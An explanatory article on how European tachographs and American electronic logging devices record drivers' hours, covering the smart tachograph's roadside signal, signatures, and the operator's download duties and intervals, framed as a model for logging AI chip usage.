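# Remote and physical retrieval of data from mandatory truck recorders, and what it suggests for AI chips

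## What do tachographs and electronic logging devices record, and for whom?

A tachograph is a recorder fixed in a truck or coach that logs when the vehicle moves, how fast and how far, and what its driver is doing. European Union law requires one in most heavy commercial vehicles. The American counterpart is the electronic logging device (ELD), which most drivers of interstate trucks must use. Officials use both to check whether drivers keep to legal limits on their hours, so they need data from a machine that belongs to the company they are inspecting. Anyone who wants usage logs from AI chips (records of how much computation a chip did and of what kind) would have the same difficulty. European regulators have been working on it with digital recorders since 2006.

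### Why hours have limits, and why the law wants a recorder

Tired drivers are more likely to crash. American rules limit the time a driver spends on the task and leave room for sleep, as the National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* explains. Besides road safety, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) aims to protect working conditions and fair competition. A haulier whose drivers skip their rest can undercut law-abiding competitors.

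The main limits for goods drivers are these.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a day | 9 hours; 10 hours at most twice a week | 11 hours, after 10 consecutive hours off duty |
| Length of the working day | New daily rest within 24 hours of the end of the last rest | No driving beyond the 14th hour after coming on duty |
| Break | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving |
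| Daily rest | 11 hours; 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests | 10 hours |
| Longer periods | 56 hours of driving in a week, 90 in two weeks | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 |
| Weekly rest | 45 hours, reducible to 24 with later compensation | 34 hours off duty restarts the 7- or 8-day count |

The European Labour Authority (2023) gives drivers the same basic European figures, and the American column follows the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety regulator. Both systems allow some extra time. American drivers who meet adverse conditions get up to two extra hours, and European drivers may in exceptional circumstances exceed the limits by one or two hours to reach home or base.

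Most of these limits apply to total hours over days or weeks. An officer who stops a truck cannot see that its driver is in the 91st hour of driving in a fortnight, and the same European Union regulation states that the two-week limit cannot be enforced unless roadside checks cover the whole two weeks. Enforcement therefore requires a record of past driving. Drivers keep paper records themselves, and both they and their employers may gain from an extra hour at the wheel. Rules in both the EU and the United States address this incentive. The EU regulation forbids operators to pay by distance or load where such pay encourages infringements. In its ELD rule, FMCSA (2015) forbids operators to harass drivers into breaking the limits, and requires a device that permits only limited edits and never changes the original record.

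FMCSA expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. It estimated yearly benefits of about $3.0 billion, including about $2.4 billion from reduced paperwork, against costs of about $1.8 billion. The agency made all of these forecasts before anyone had to comply.

A recorder only partly replaces the driver's word because it measures motion. When the truck is stationary, the device cannot tell loading from sleeping, so the driver has to enter which it was. FMCSA acknowledges that ELD data alone cannot verify time spent on duty but not driving, so it also requires operators to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, such as bills of lading, expense receipts and payroll records.

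### The parts of a tachograph and the people who hold the keys

A motion sensor at the gearbox produces a signal for speed and distance and sends it in encrypted form to the vehicle unit, the part of the tachograph in the cab. A workshop pairs the two, and if someone interferes with the cable or puts other equipment between them, the vehicle unit detects and stores the attempt, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs*. The unit is about the size of a car radio. It contains a processor, a clock, two card slots, a display, a printer and a connector for copying data (Ireland's Road Safety Authority, 2008).

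The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) sets out what a tachograph stores. The unit records distance and speed, the time, the driver's identity and activity, and every calibration, repair and official check. It also records "events" (abnormal operation that may come from attempted fraud) and "faults" (abnormal operation that may come from a breakdown). Smart tachographs, which have satellite positioning and a short-range radio link to inspectors, also record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The regulation bars the unit from permanently storing any other position data, which rules out a continuous record of the vehicle's movements.

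The vehicle unit holds about twelve months of records. New data then overwrites the oldest records, which are lost unless someone has already copied them.

Access runs through smart cards, which the Joint Research Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the European Commission's science service, describes one by one:

- The **driver card** is personal, and a driver may hold only one. It goes into the slot before driving starts and stores that driver's activities, whichever truck they happen in. The European Commission's *Tachograph* puts its memory at 56 days or more.
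- The **company card** belongs to the operator, the firm that runs the trucks. With it the operator can lock its own data against other firms, and read or copy what it has locked.
- The **control card** belongs to the inspecting authority and opens everything in the unit.
- The **workshop card** lets an approved technician install and calibrate the device. It is the only one of the four with a PIN.

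Someone without a card can still get a printout, but with names and card numbers blanked out.

The device maker has no card for routine access to drivers' records. Its influence comes before a model goes on sale, when the maker must obtain certificates for security, function and interoperability with other makers' equipment, and then type approval from a national authority. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2135/98* (1998) already required the recorder, the card and the gearbox connection together to withstand tests by experts who knew current tampering methods.

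### The parts of an ELD

An ELD's parts are less tightly integrated than a tachograph's. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices* explains that the ELD connects to the truck's engine and records driving time automatically. According to *What is an electronic logging device?*, by the vendor Motive, it is usually a small unit connected to the engine's control module, often through the diagnostic port, and paired with a screen, which may be an app on a phone or tablet. The driver logs in to an account, whereas a European driver would insert a card. Portable units are legal if the driver mounts them in a fixed and visible position while operating the truck (FMCSA, 2018).

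The operator or the device's provider often uses a central system to store or manage the logs, and FMCSA counts that system as part of the ELD. Because the logs may be stored on the provider's computers, the provider has a continuing role in the American system that a European device maker does not need to have. The operator must keep the records for six months, with a back-up on a separate device.

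Under FMCSA's 2015 rule, the provider, meaning the manufacturer or packager, is also responsible for registering and certifying its own device. The agency can remove a model from its list if it later finds problems. American inspectors therefore deal with many designs whose makers have declared them compliant, while European inspectors deal with a few that passed outside tests first.

### Scope and dates

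In Europe, the main tachograph requirement covers new goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and vehicles that carry more than nine people including the driver. Exemptions include emergency services and scheduled buses on routes up to 50 kilometres. For decades these vehicles used analogue tachographs, which scratched a trace on a paper disc. New vehicles had to have a digital tachograph from 1 May 2006. Version 1 of the smart tachograph followed on 15 June 2019. According to the news site EU Reporter, version 2 followed for new heavy vehicles on 21 August 2023.

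Version 2 automatically records border crossings, and it also records the truck's position during loading and unloading. This helps officials enforce the rules on foreign hauliers who take domestic jobs. Owners of trucks in international traffic had to replace older non-smart devices by 31 December 2024 and version 1 units by 18 August 2025.

Version 2 of the smart tachograph is meant to authenticate the satellite signal to make false positions harder to feed in, but the satellite service for this only became operational on 24 July 2025. Until then, manufacturers shipped "transitional" units with the function switched off. Trucks already registered with these units may keep them as they are, according to the Irish Road Safety Authority's *Smart tachograph 2*.

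Vans were the last vehicles to come under the mandate. Since 1 July 2026, those over 2.5 tonnes have needed a version 2 device if they carry goods across borders for hire or reward. According to the solicitor Georgina Power, a courier who delivers customers' goods to France is probably covered, while a builder who takes his own tools abroad may be exempt. British vans that never leave the country are also outside the mandate (Salisbury, 2026, *Tachograph rules change*).

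The United States took less time to require ELDs, but the process was no smoother. FMCSA issued its first rule in April 2010, and a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011. Congress then ordered the agency to require ELDs, and the final rule appeared in December 2015 with a compliance date of 18 December 2017. Operators that already used an older type of automatic recorder had until December 2019 to switch. Since then, only devices on FMCSA's register satisfy the rule, as J. J. Keller's *Electronic Logging Frequently Asked Questions* points out. Drivers may still keep paper logs if they need logs on no more than 8 days in any 30, are delivering the vehicle they are driving, or drive a vehicle that predates model year 2000. Short-haul drivers who work under a timecard exception need neither paper logs nor an ELD.

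### Check values and digital signatures

A check value and a digital signature both help the reader of a record tell whether it has changed since it left the device, but they differ greatly in strength.

Suppose a device records that a driver drove from 08:00 to 12:50 without a break, twenty minutes over the European limit. A crude check value for this record is the sum of the digits in the two times, 0+8+0+0+1+2+5+0 = 16, which the device stores beside the record. If a transmission error turns 12:50 into 12:58, the digits add up to 24, which doesn't match the stored 16. But if the operator deliberately changes 12:50 to 12:20, he can also replace the 16 with the new sum, 13, and the record will pass the check. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can alter the record can also recalculate its check value.

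A digital signature uses a secret number in the calculation. Suppose the vehicle unit's secret number is 7, and the numbers 3 and 33 are public. To sign the honest record, whose digits add up to 16, the unit raises 16 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25. To check the signature, an inspector raises 25 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 16, which matches the sum. The doctored record's digits add up to 13, but the same check on its signature still gives 16. The operator can't make a signature for 13 without the secret number, which never leaves the unit.

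(The numbers here are toys. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret from there, and 12:05 has the same digit sum as 12:50. Real schemes use numbers far too large to attack in this way, and a fingerprint of the record for which nobody knows how to construct a second match.)

European law defines downloading as copying stored files "together with the digital signature", so an inspector can check whether a file has been altered even after it has spent months on the operator's computer. For US devices, *FMCSA ELD Requirements*, an online compilation of the rule's technical content, lists check values for each event, each line and the whole file. Neither the tachograph nor the ELD can do anything about false data it receives from outside. If a tachograph's motion sensor reports that the truck is standing still while the wheels are turning, the vehicle unit will store that reading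 with a valid signature.

### Status message, recent logs, full record

A European inspector's equipment can query a smart tachograph as the truck drives past. The tachograph replies with the roadside signal, a short encrypted status message that includes warnings such as a sensor fault or driving without a valid card. The law calls this remote early detection. The signal helps an officer decide which truck to stop, but the law forbids automatic fines based on it.

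After the stop, the officer compares the driver's logs from the last days or weeks with the hour limits. In Europe, the period checked increased from 28 days to 56 at the end of 2024. American officers ask for the ELD's logs, which the driver sends over the internet or through a local connection.

A download copies the files stored on a vehicle unit or driver card, usually in full. In Europe, the operator is mainly responsible for downloads. It must make them at fixed intervals, whether or not an inspector asks for the data, and keep the copies for at least twelve months.

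It is tempting to line these up on one scale, with remote access at the thin end and physical access at the thick end. The roadside signal invites this, being both remote and brief. But how the data travels and how much of it travels are separate choices, and every combination exists:

| | Summary | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|
| **Over a wireless or internet link** | Roadside signal from a passing truck | Tachograph download over a mobile network; ELD logs by web service or email |
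| **By hand, at the truck** | Current driving and break times on the tachograph's display | Tachograph download by cable or card reader; ELD logs on a USB stick |

The terms in the regulations do not always make clear how the data travels or where the officer is. The American rule counts a Bluetooth transfer as "local" even though it uses the internet, because, according to guidance from J. J. Keller, "local" refers to the ELD, which needs no internet connection of its own. An American officer may stand next to the cab and still receive the log through a distant server. In Europe, an officer can examine a year of downloaded records without going near a truck, since the operator must make them accessible from its premises "either directly or remotely".

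## What does a European truck transmit to a roadside inspector?

A truck with a smart tachograph sends data to inspectors only when one of their readers requests it. The reply, called the roadside signal, is about 100 bytes long and contains the registration plate number and a summary of recent problems with the recorder. The first version did not include driving hours, so an officer could learn from it that someone might have tampered with the tachograph, but had to stop the truck to find out how long the driver had been at the wheel.

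Appendix 14 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out the procedure down to individual bits.

### One reading, step by step

The vehicle unit in the cab composes the message. A small radio called the windscreen unit stores the message and sends it through an antenna on or near the front windscreen. Manufacturers may build the radio's electronics into the vehicle unit instead, but the antenna must stay on or near the windscreen.

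While the ignition is on, the vehicle unit composes a new message every 60 seconds from the data in its memory, whether or not an inspector is nearby. It adds the time, encrypts the message and sends it by cable or Bluetooth to the windscreen unit, which stores it in place of the previous one. The windscreen unit must have constant power and retain its memory when the ignition is off, so a parked truck can still reply with its last message.

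A reading then goes like this:

1. The officer puts a control card, the inspecting authority's smart card, into the reader.
2. The officer points the reader at the middle of the windscreen, either from the roadside or from another vehicle in the traffic.
3. The reader broadcasts a list of the services it supports. If the list includes the one for freight vehicles, the windscreen unit requests a time slot of its own, so that its reply does not collide with another truck's, and the reader grants one. Otherwise the windscreen unit stays silent.
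4. The windscreen unit uses the slot to list the applications it supports. The reader picks tachograph monitoring and requests the message.
5. The windscreen unit sends the message, still encrypted.
6. The reader checks the message for transmission errors and requests it again if necessary. Once it has a good copy, it sends a release command, which closes the session.
7. With the help of the control card, the reader verifies and decrypts the message and displays the result. The officer decides whether to stop the truck, or asks a colleague to stop it.

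After the release command, the windscreen unit will not reconnect to the same reader until it has been out of range for 255 seconds or the reader has changed its identifier. A truck queuing at a checkpoint therefore doesn't keep replying to the same reader.

The windscreen unit does not check the identity of the reader requesting data. In the specification's example request, the field for access credentials is empty, so anyone who built a suitable radio could collect the encrypted message. They could not read it, because decryption needs a control card or, for testing, a workshop card. The message is already secured when it reaches the windscreen unit, so the unit needs no secret keys, which is an advantage because it is easy to reach and replace. Skipping identity checks also saves time during the brief contact between truck and reader.

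The message has its own protection against alteration. *DSRC CAN Interface Specification for the Smart Tachograph application*, written by the tachograph manufacturers and published by Baldini and Chiaramello (2022), gives the message's exact layout. In its example, 67 bytes of encrypted content are followed by one byte giving the length of the rest, then 28 bytes of security data that end with a message authentication code. The code's length varies, so the whole message can be 96, 100 or 104 bytes long.

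A message authentication code is a check value that only someone with a secret key can compute. An outsider who changes the message cannot produce a matching code, so the officer can be confident that a genuine tachograph composed it. But unlike with a digital signature, only someone with the same key can check the code, and anyone with that key could in principle have made it. The code is good enough for choosing which truck to stop, but it is weaker evidence than a signed download in a dispute with the operator.

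The registration number and timestamp in the message help the officer spot a substitute. If the registration number differs from the one on the truck's plate, the reply came from another vehicle or from a unit that belongs in one. If someone recorded a clean message last week and retransmitted it, the timestamp would be a week old.

### The nineteen items in the first version

The encrypted part of the first version contained nineteen items. Besides the plate, they were yes/no flags, times and a few numbers.

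| Kind | Items |
|---|---|
| Text (1) | Registration plate |
| Yes/no flags (9) | Speeding event; driving without a valid card; no valid driver card in the unit now; card inserted while driving; motion data error; vehicle motion conflict; second driver card in the unit; current activity other than driving; last card session not properly closed |
| Times (6) | Last adjustment of the clock; latest attempt to breach security; latest calibration; the calibration before that; first installation of the vehicle unit; latest update of the message |
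| Counts and other numbers (3) | Power supply interruptions; code for sensor faults; last recorded speed |

A motion data error is a problem with the data the vehicle unit receives from the motion sensor at the gearbox. A vehicle motion conflict is a mismatch between the sensor's data and another source, such as the satellite receiver. For example, if the sensor shows the truck standing still while its satellite position moves along a motorway, one of the two is wrong.

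Some of the flags have innocent explanations. A second driver card usually means that two drivers are sharing the work, and an activity other than driving is normal for a parked truck. Other flags become informative in combination. If a truck passes at speed and its message shows both "driving" and "no valid driver card", someone is probably driving without a card. A card inserted while driving may mean that the driver started without it to hide some time at the wheel, or forgot it and put it in at the first traffic light.

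The sensor fault code is a single number that shows which of three faults occurred, if any. A 0 means no fault, 1 means a sensor fault, 2 means a satellite receiver fault, and 3 means a communication error with an external satellite receiver. The values 4 to 7 stand for the possible combinations of these faults.

The European Commission's definition of the item for power supply interruptions is contradictory. One column of the table requires the vehicle unit to send the longest interruption, but the next describes the value as the number of interruptions. A value of 5 could therefore mean five power cuts or one cut lasting five units of time. The European Union's tachograph regulation lists the longest interruption as the permitted item, which suggests that "number" was a mistake. Amendments to the appendix did not correct it.

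### What "last 10 days of occurrence" means

Five of the nine flags cover the "last 10 days of occurrence": speeding, driving without a valid card, inserting a card while driving, motion data errors and vehicle motion conflicts. The items for power cuts and sensor faults use the same window. Read literally, the phrase means the last ten days on which the event happened, which may not be the last ten calendar days.

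Suppose a vehicle unit recorded motion data errors on ten different days in January and February, and none since. In June, the flag is off if the unit checks the last ten calendar days, but on if it checks the last ten days on which an error occurred. Under the second reading, the flag turns off only if the unit has no such event left in its memory, and an officer who sees the flag cannot know whether the error happened yesterday or months ago. The European Commission used both wordings in its instruction to the vehicle unit for vehicle motion conflicts, referring at one point to the "last 10 days" and at another to the last 10 days of occurrence.

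Items that contain a time are easier to interpret. The latest attempt to breach security may be years old, but the message includes its date, so the officer can ignore it if it is too old to matter.

The message also contains slightly more than the legislature approved. Article 9 of the European Union's Regulation 165/2014 lists the events and data to which the message must relate, such as security breaches, power interruptions, time adjustments and the two latest calibrations. The message includes three items that are not on that list, which are a second driver card, the driver's current activity and a card session that was not properly closed. All three help an officer interpret the other items, and the phrase "relate to" may be loose enough to allow them, but they show how a short list in a law can grow when engineers turn it into a data format.

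### Driving time joins the message

The first version of the signal was designed to reveal tampering and misuse, not excessive driving time. A driver who had exceeded the limit of 90 hours in a fortnight, using his own card and an untampered tachograph, therefore produced a message that showed no problem.

In 2020 the European Union closed the gap in the law by adding "exceeding maximum driving time" to the list in Article 9. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2021/1228 then changed the message for version 2 tachographs. The new items include the driver's driving time since the last break and over the day, the week and the fortnight. They also include the time of the latest satellite position that the unit could authenticate. A "transitional" version 2 unit has its authentication function switched off, so it has no authenticated position to report.

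An officer with a reader can now spot a driver who may have driven too long, as well as a recorder that has been tampered with. The officer can't tell from the figures alone whether the driver has broken the law, because the limits have exceptions and the message is too short to include the driver's reasons.

Both versions of the message will remain in use for some time, because a truck that never leaves its own country may still have a version 1 unit. Baldini and Chiaramello list a separate identifier for each version, so that the vehicle unit and the windscreen unit can use the same one.

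### Is there time to read a passing truck?

At 90 km/h, a truck travels 25 metres per second. The workshop test for the radio link covers distances from 2 to 10 metres, so it is reasonable to assume a reading zone 8 metres deep. The truck would cross that zone in 8 / 25 = 0.32 seconds.

The windscreen unit sends at 250 kilobits per second. At that rate, a 200-byte message, roughly twice the real size, would take 6.4 milliseconds (1,600 bits / 250,000 bits per second). The truck is in the zone for fifty times that long.

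The message is only one part of the exchange, however. The appendix gives example lengths for the other transmissions, and the reader sends at 500 kilobits per second, twice the windscreen unit's rate. These figures give the following times:

| Transmission | Sender | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of services | Reader | 22 bytes | 0.35 ms |
| Request for a time slot | Truck | 9 bytes | 0.29 ms |
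| Grant of a time slot | Reader | 9 bytes | 0.14 ms |
| List of applications | Truck | 30 bytes | 0.96 ms |
| Request for the message | Reader | 15 bytes | 0.24 ms |
| Message | Truck | 200 bytes (illustrative) | 6.40 ms |
| Release command | Reader | 14 bytes | 0.22 ms |

The total is 8.6 milliseconds, or as much as 13.6 if the windscreen unit has to wake up first, which can take up to 5 milliseconds. The exchange would fit into 0.32 seconds more than twenty times at that length. Pauses between the transmissions reduce that number but still leave time for several failed attempts. A real message of about 100 bytes takes only 3.2 milliseconds to send.

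Speed is therefore a smaller obstacle than pointing the reader at the right windscreen with nothing in the way. The European Commission describes failed reads as common. The workshop test requires the connection to succeed in more than 99% of 1,000 attempts, but it does not reproduce traffic, bad weather or an officer's unsteady hand. An officer driving just ahead of the truck at the same speed has an advantage, because the truck stays in range and the reader can keep trying for as long as necessary.

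The message can be up to a minute old, because the vehicle unit composes a new one only every 60 seconds. A truck at 90 km/h covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, so the "last recorded speed" may come from a stretch of road with a different speed limit. Similarly, a driver who pulled his card out half a minute ago may still appear to have it inserted. A minute's delay makes no difference for driving times or calibration dates.

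The appendix also advises officers not to use readers within 200 metres of a working 5.8 GHz gantry, whose equipment uses the same kind of radio link as the tachograph.

### When a truck does not reply

A driver who knows that the tachograph has recorded something suspicious cannot alter the encrypted message without invalidating its authentication code, but he may be able to stop the message from reaching the reader. The rules treat this differently depending on where he interferes.

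If someone cuts the connection between the vehicle unit and the windscreen unit, the vehicle unit records it. The windscreen unit has to acknowledge every message it receives. In the manufacturers' specification published by Baldini and Chiaramello, it has 10 seconds to respond, and the vehicle unit stops waiting after 15. If no acknowledgement arrives, or if more than three in a row indicate a failure, the vehicle unit stores a communication fault and should then restart the connection. It must also keep a file of its internal communication failures under a name that inspectors can easily find. The nineteen items transmitted in the first version don't include this fault, so the officer learns of it only after stopping the truck.

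Covering the antenna with foil is harder to detect. The vehicle unit keeps sending messages to the windscreen unit and receiving acknowledgements, because the connection between them still works. Nothing in the truck detects that the foil is blocking the radio waves. The European Commission accepted that the truck cannot log a failed read, because it doesn't detect the attempt, and gave the task to the roadside reader. The reader must count the sessions that start but end without a message, and the messages it fails to decrypt, and store the time of each.

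If the antenna is fully covered, no session starts, so neither kind of failure occurs. For that case, the Commission says only that officers need a way to log the failed attempt and warn colleagues further along the road, who can then stop the truck. It leaves the details to the readers' designers.

The officer also has to consider innocent explanations. Another vehicle may be in the way, or the officer may have aimed badly. Wi-Fi, radar and thunderstorms can all disturb the link. When the European Commission first adopted the appendix, it ruled out metal objects near the antenna, including name badges, stickers, sun visors and windscreen wipers at rest. A driver with a metal nameplate in the window may have blocked the signal without knowing it existed. A truck from before June 2019 that runs only within its own country may have an older tachograph with no radio link.

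Because a missing signal is such weak evidence of wrongdoing, the rules make interference itself an offence. Disconnecting the windscreen unit or the antenna violates the tachograph regulation, and so does deliberately masking the antenna, whatever the message would have shown. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would do best to cover the antenna and blame the weather. An officer still has to stop the truck to find out whether the antenna is covered, but the operator then risks a penalty even if the officer finds nothing else. The Commission also requires any cable between the antenna and the windscreen unit to be difficult to disconnect illegally.

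The appendix provides an echo test so that workshops and authorities can tell a broken radio from a blocked one. The tester's equipment sends 100 bytes of arbitrary data, and the windscreen unit sends them back. The tester needs no card or key and sees no data from the tachograph. A returned echo confirms that the radio and antenna work, but not that the vehicle unit is supplying fresh or correct messages, so a second test covers the whole path. A technician places a test reader 2 to 10 metres in front of the vehicle, inserts a workshop card and checks that the reader can verify and decrypt a real message.

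### The legal limits on a reading

An authority learns from each reading where a particular truck was at a particular time. European law forbids the vehicle unit to keep a continuous record of the truck's movements, but an authority with enough readers could assemble one by keeping all the messages. Several limits in Article 9 of the European Union's Regulation 165/2014 prevent this or keep the signal from serving as more than a reason to stop a truck.

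The tachograph may communicate only when an authority's equipment requests it. A truck that broadcast its status all day would reveal its presence to anyone with a receiver, even if they couldn't decrypt the data. In practice this protection is limited because the windscreen unit responds to any request in the right format, but a tracker would still have to transmit a request and get close to the truck.

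Authorities may use the data only to check compliance with the tachograph regulation. They may share it only with authorities that control driving and rest times, or with courts in an ongoing case. These limits matter because a tax office could use the data to compare a haulier's declared journeys with roadside sightings of its trucks, and a competitor could use it to work out the haulier's routes. The operator cannot read its own trucks' roadside signals, because only the authorities and, for testing, workshops have access, but it can find the underlying events in its downloads.

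The radio link would support many other uses, so this limit depends entirely on the law. The European Commission required the same equipment to be able to carry other kinds of data, such as the truck's weight. The manufacturers' specification already has a format for this, with a field for the weight on each axle, although Baldini and Chiaramello describe it as for future use only.

The message must not identify the driver. Article 9 leaves the driver's name off its list of permitted data, and Appendix 14 adds an explicit ban. An officer doesn't need a name to decide which truck to stop, and can read it from the driver card afterwards. This protects the driver only partly, because the message contains the registration plate, and anyone who also has the operator's staff rota can work out who was driving. This has mattered more since 2021, because the newer message describes one person's work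 over a fortnight, whereas the older one mostly described the state of a machine.

Deletion is the main safeguard against authorities building a record of trucks' movements. They may store the data only for the duration of the roadside check and must delete it within three hours of receiving it, unless it indicates possible manipulation or misuse. Suppose an officer reads two trucks at 10:00. One message shows no sign of either, so the authority must delete it by 13:00 at the latest. The other shows a motion data error, so the authority may keep it while the officer examines the truck. If the examination doesn't confirm any misuse, the authority must delete that message too.

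How well this works depends on how often the flags are on. If a flag stays on for months after a single bad day, as the literal reading of "last 10 days of occurrence" implies, many harmless trucks will fall under the exception. Authorities must still delete their data once an inspection clears them. The rule is less clear about a flagged truck that nobody stops, because Article 9 ties the final deletion to the "ensuing roadside check", which never takes place. The Commission's appendix is stricter and says that authorities must destroy the data after using it to decide which vehicle to stop.

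A reading must never lead to an automatic fine or penalty for the driver or the operator. Most of the items in the message have more than one explanation. A power cut to the recorder may be an attempt to stop it recording or the result of a flat battery, and a sensor fault may be due to sabotage or wear. The message can't be used to identify the person responsible, and its authentication code would not convince a sceptical court. Automatic fines would also give drivers a much stronger reason to block the signal by covering their antennas than the prospect of an inspection does.

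Operators must tell their drivers that inspectors can read the tachograph remotely. Drivers would otherwise have no way of noticing, because inspectors don't stop the truck and the tachograph sends the message without any action by the driver.

Article 9 also requires authorities to have readers "to an appropriate extent", so they largely decide how many to have. Officers may still stop a truck that sends a clean message, as part of random checks that take account of the operator's past infringements. They need that freedom because a vehicle unit that has stored false data without raising a warning will also send a clean message.

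## Who downloads the full tachograph record, and how?

The operator downloads the full record and keeps it. The operator must copy each driver card at least every 28 days and each vehicle unit at least every 90 days. European law does not require operators to send the files to an authority. An inspector who wants the full record reads it from the card and the vehicle unit at the roadside, or asks the operator for its copies.

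### What the operator must copy

The European Union's driving-time regulation of 2006 made operators responsible for downloads but left the European Commission to set the maximum intervals between them. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010) set these at 28 days for driver cards and 90 days for the truck's recorder. It also requires operators to download the data "in such a way that no data is lost", which can require earlier downloads. If a busy driver's card fills up in three weeks, the operator has to copy it within three weeks.

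The duty covers everything the tachograph records except detailed speed data. The Commission explains only that it defined the relevant data to reduce the burden on operators, but the size of the memory suggests a more specific reason. According to the Irish Road Safety Authority's *About tachograph equipment*, a digital tachograph stores the vehicle's speed for the previous 24 hours of driving. A truck driven nine hours a day overwrites that data in less than three days, so a rule against losing any of it would have forced operators to download every truck about twice a week. Operators may still copy the speed data, and they must still download speeding events, which the vehicle unit stores separately.

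The rules are less clear about how to count the days. The preamble to the Commission's regulation counts only days with a recorded activity, while the article that sets the intervals just gives the numbers. Under the preamble's count, a driver who works Monday to Friday needs more than five weeks to reach 28 days, and a truck that runs five days a week needs 18 weeks to reach 90. *Tachografy povinně v dodávkách od července! Pozor na lhůty a pokuty*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, tells van owners newly covered by the rules to count calendar days. That is the safer reading, because a preamble can help interpret a rule but does not create one.

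### How the intervals relate to the memory

A tachograph system has two memories because it follows two things. In its 1998 regulation, the European Union wanted a record of the driver's work over the last few days and of the vehicle's over several months. The capacities of the driver card and the vehicle unit have developed as follows:

| Generation | Driver card | Vehicle unit |
|---|---|---|
| First digital tachographs (2006) | 28 days | 365 days |
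| Smart tachograph, version 1 (2019) | At least 28 days | 365 days |
| Smart tachograph, version 2 (2023) | 56 days or more | About a year |

These figures assume average use. For version 1, the European Commission defines an average day on a driver card as 93 changes of activity, such as from driving to a break. Its specification requires a card to hold at least 28 such days, or about 28 × 93 = 2,604 changes. A long-distance driver with 60 changes a day would fill that space in around six weeks, and a delivery driver with 150 would fill it in less than three. Manufacturers may provide more space, although the RSA describes 28 days as the most a card can store.

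The same specification sets a larger storage capacity for the vehicle unit. The European Commission assumes six drivers and 256 activity changes a day, or 93,440 changes over 365 days. Few trucks have six drivers a day, so most units can probably store more than a year of activity.

When a card is full, each new record replaces the oldest. Suppose a card has room for exactly 28 days, and the operator copies it on the evening of Sunday 1 March 2026. The driver then adds a record every day, including manual entries for days off.

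| Date | What happens | Days on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 29 March | Last day on which a download would copy everything | 2 to 29 March |
| Monday 30 March | The new record overwrites 2 March | 3 to 30 March |
| Friday 3 April | The operator downloads the card, five days late | 7 March to 3 April |

The records for 2 to 6 March, a whole working week, are no longer on the card. If the driver spent that week in one of the operator's own trucks, its vehicle unit still has his driving times and card number. But the unit doesn't store activities that a driver enters by hand, so an afternoon's work in the warehouse would be missing. Any driving in another firm's truck would be missing too. So an operator that forgets to download a card can't rely on the vehicle unit to fill the gap.

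With a 56-day card, the same delay would not lose any data, although the operator would still have missed the deadline if the authority counts calendar days. The Commission chose the interval when cards only had to hold 28 days and hasn't extended it since. Driver cards are valid for up to five years, so some older cards may remain in use until 2028.

The 28-day interval thus matches the minimum memory of the older cards, with no margin, while the 90-day interval leaves a wide one. After a download on 1 March 2026, the operator has until 30 May to copy the vehicle unit again, but even with six drivers a day the unit would not start to overwrite the new records until March 2027. Memory alone doesn't explain why the Commission chose 90 days. In its preamble, the Commission calls regular downloads necessary for effective control of drivers and operators. A shorter interval also means that less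 data is lost if a unit breaks down or burns with the truck, and a manager who sees the record within three months can still correct a driver who keeps skipping breaks.

Records of events can disappear much sooner than records of driving. A version 1 card stores only the six most recent events of each type. If the tachograph's power supply fails seven times in a week, the seventh failure overwrites the first, even if the card still has room for driving times. An operator who took the ban on losing data literally would have to download the card that week.

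### Download key, card reader or mobile network

According to Auto.cz, the simplest way for operators to copy the data is with a download key, a portable device that plugs into the vehicle unit. This suits small firms whose trucks regularly return to base, but somebody has to go to each vehicle and remember to download the data on time. The operator's company card must be in the tachograph to unlock the firm's data.

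A depot can have a wall-mounted reader for driver cards. A driver returning from a trip inserts the card, and the reader sends the card's contents to the operator's server. The operator still has to download the vehicle unit's data separately.

The third method uses a mobile network. It allows the operator to download a truck that is hundreds of kilometres away, even though the vehicle unit will only release the data to someone with a company card. The card stays in the office and proves its identity from there:

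1. An employee puts the company card into a reader connected to an office computer.
2. A communication device in the truck connects the vehicle unit to the operator's software over the mobile network.
3. The vehicle unit and the company card authenticate each other. They exchange the same kind of messages as they would if the card were in the tachograph's slot, but the messages travel over the network.
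4. The vehicle unit releases the files, and the communication device sends them to the operator. If a driver card is in the tachograph, the operator can copy that as well.

Auto.cz reports that remote downloads save international hauliers thousands of crowns in fuel and lost time. One of its sources is a company in the tachograph data business, so the figure deserves some caution, but a saving is plausible. Without remote downloads, a truck that spends six weeks abroad would have to come home for a download, or the driver would have to carry a download key and send the files himself.

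The legal intervals are the same for all of these methods. An operator can fulfil its duty to copy files from the recorder in a truck's cab for years without sending anyone to the truck. Downloading every night would give the operator a fresher archive and a smaller risk of losing data, but the authorities would not automatically receive anything more.

Remote downloading is also separate from the live data that many operators use to manage their fleets. The European Union's tachograph regulation allows an external device connected to the tachograph's data interface to access personal data only with the driver's consent, so the tachograph asks drivers whether they agree. According to Aquarius IT, a supplier of tachograph software, answering "no" stops the transfer of live data to the operator's telematics provider, but the operator can still download the record from the driver's card and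 the vehicle unit afterwards.

### How inspectors obtain the record

At the roadside, an officer can read the memories of both the vehicle unit and the driver card directly. The tachograph regulation requires member states to give officers control cards and the tools to download and analyse files from both. The driver must also produce any handwritten records and printouts from that day and the previous 56 days. These cover periods when the tachograph was broken or the card was lost.

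At the operator's premises, officers can examine many drivers and trucks at once. The operator must hand over its downloaded files on request. These files may be out of date, since even an operator that keeps to the required download intervals could have last copied a driver card four weeks ago and a vehicle unit three months ago. Officers can get newer data by reading any tachographs and driver cards on site.

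Officers can also check whether the operator has been downloading on time. The vehicle unit records the date and time of each download and the company that made it, and the driver card stores the date of its last download. If a card was last downloaded in January and an officer checks it in April, the operator will have trouble claiming that it kept to the 28-day limit.

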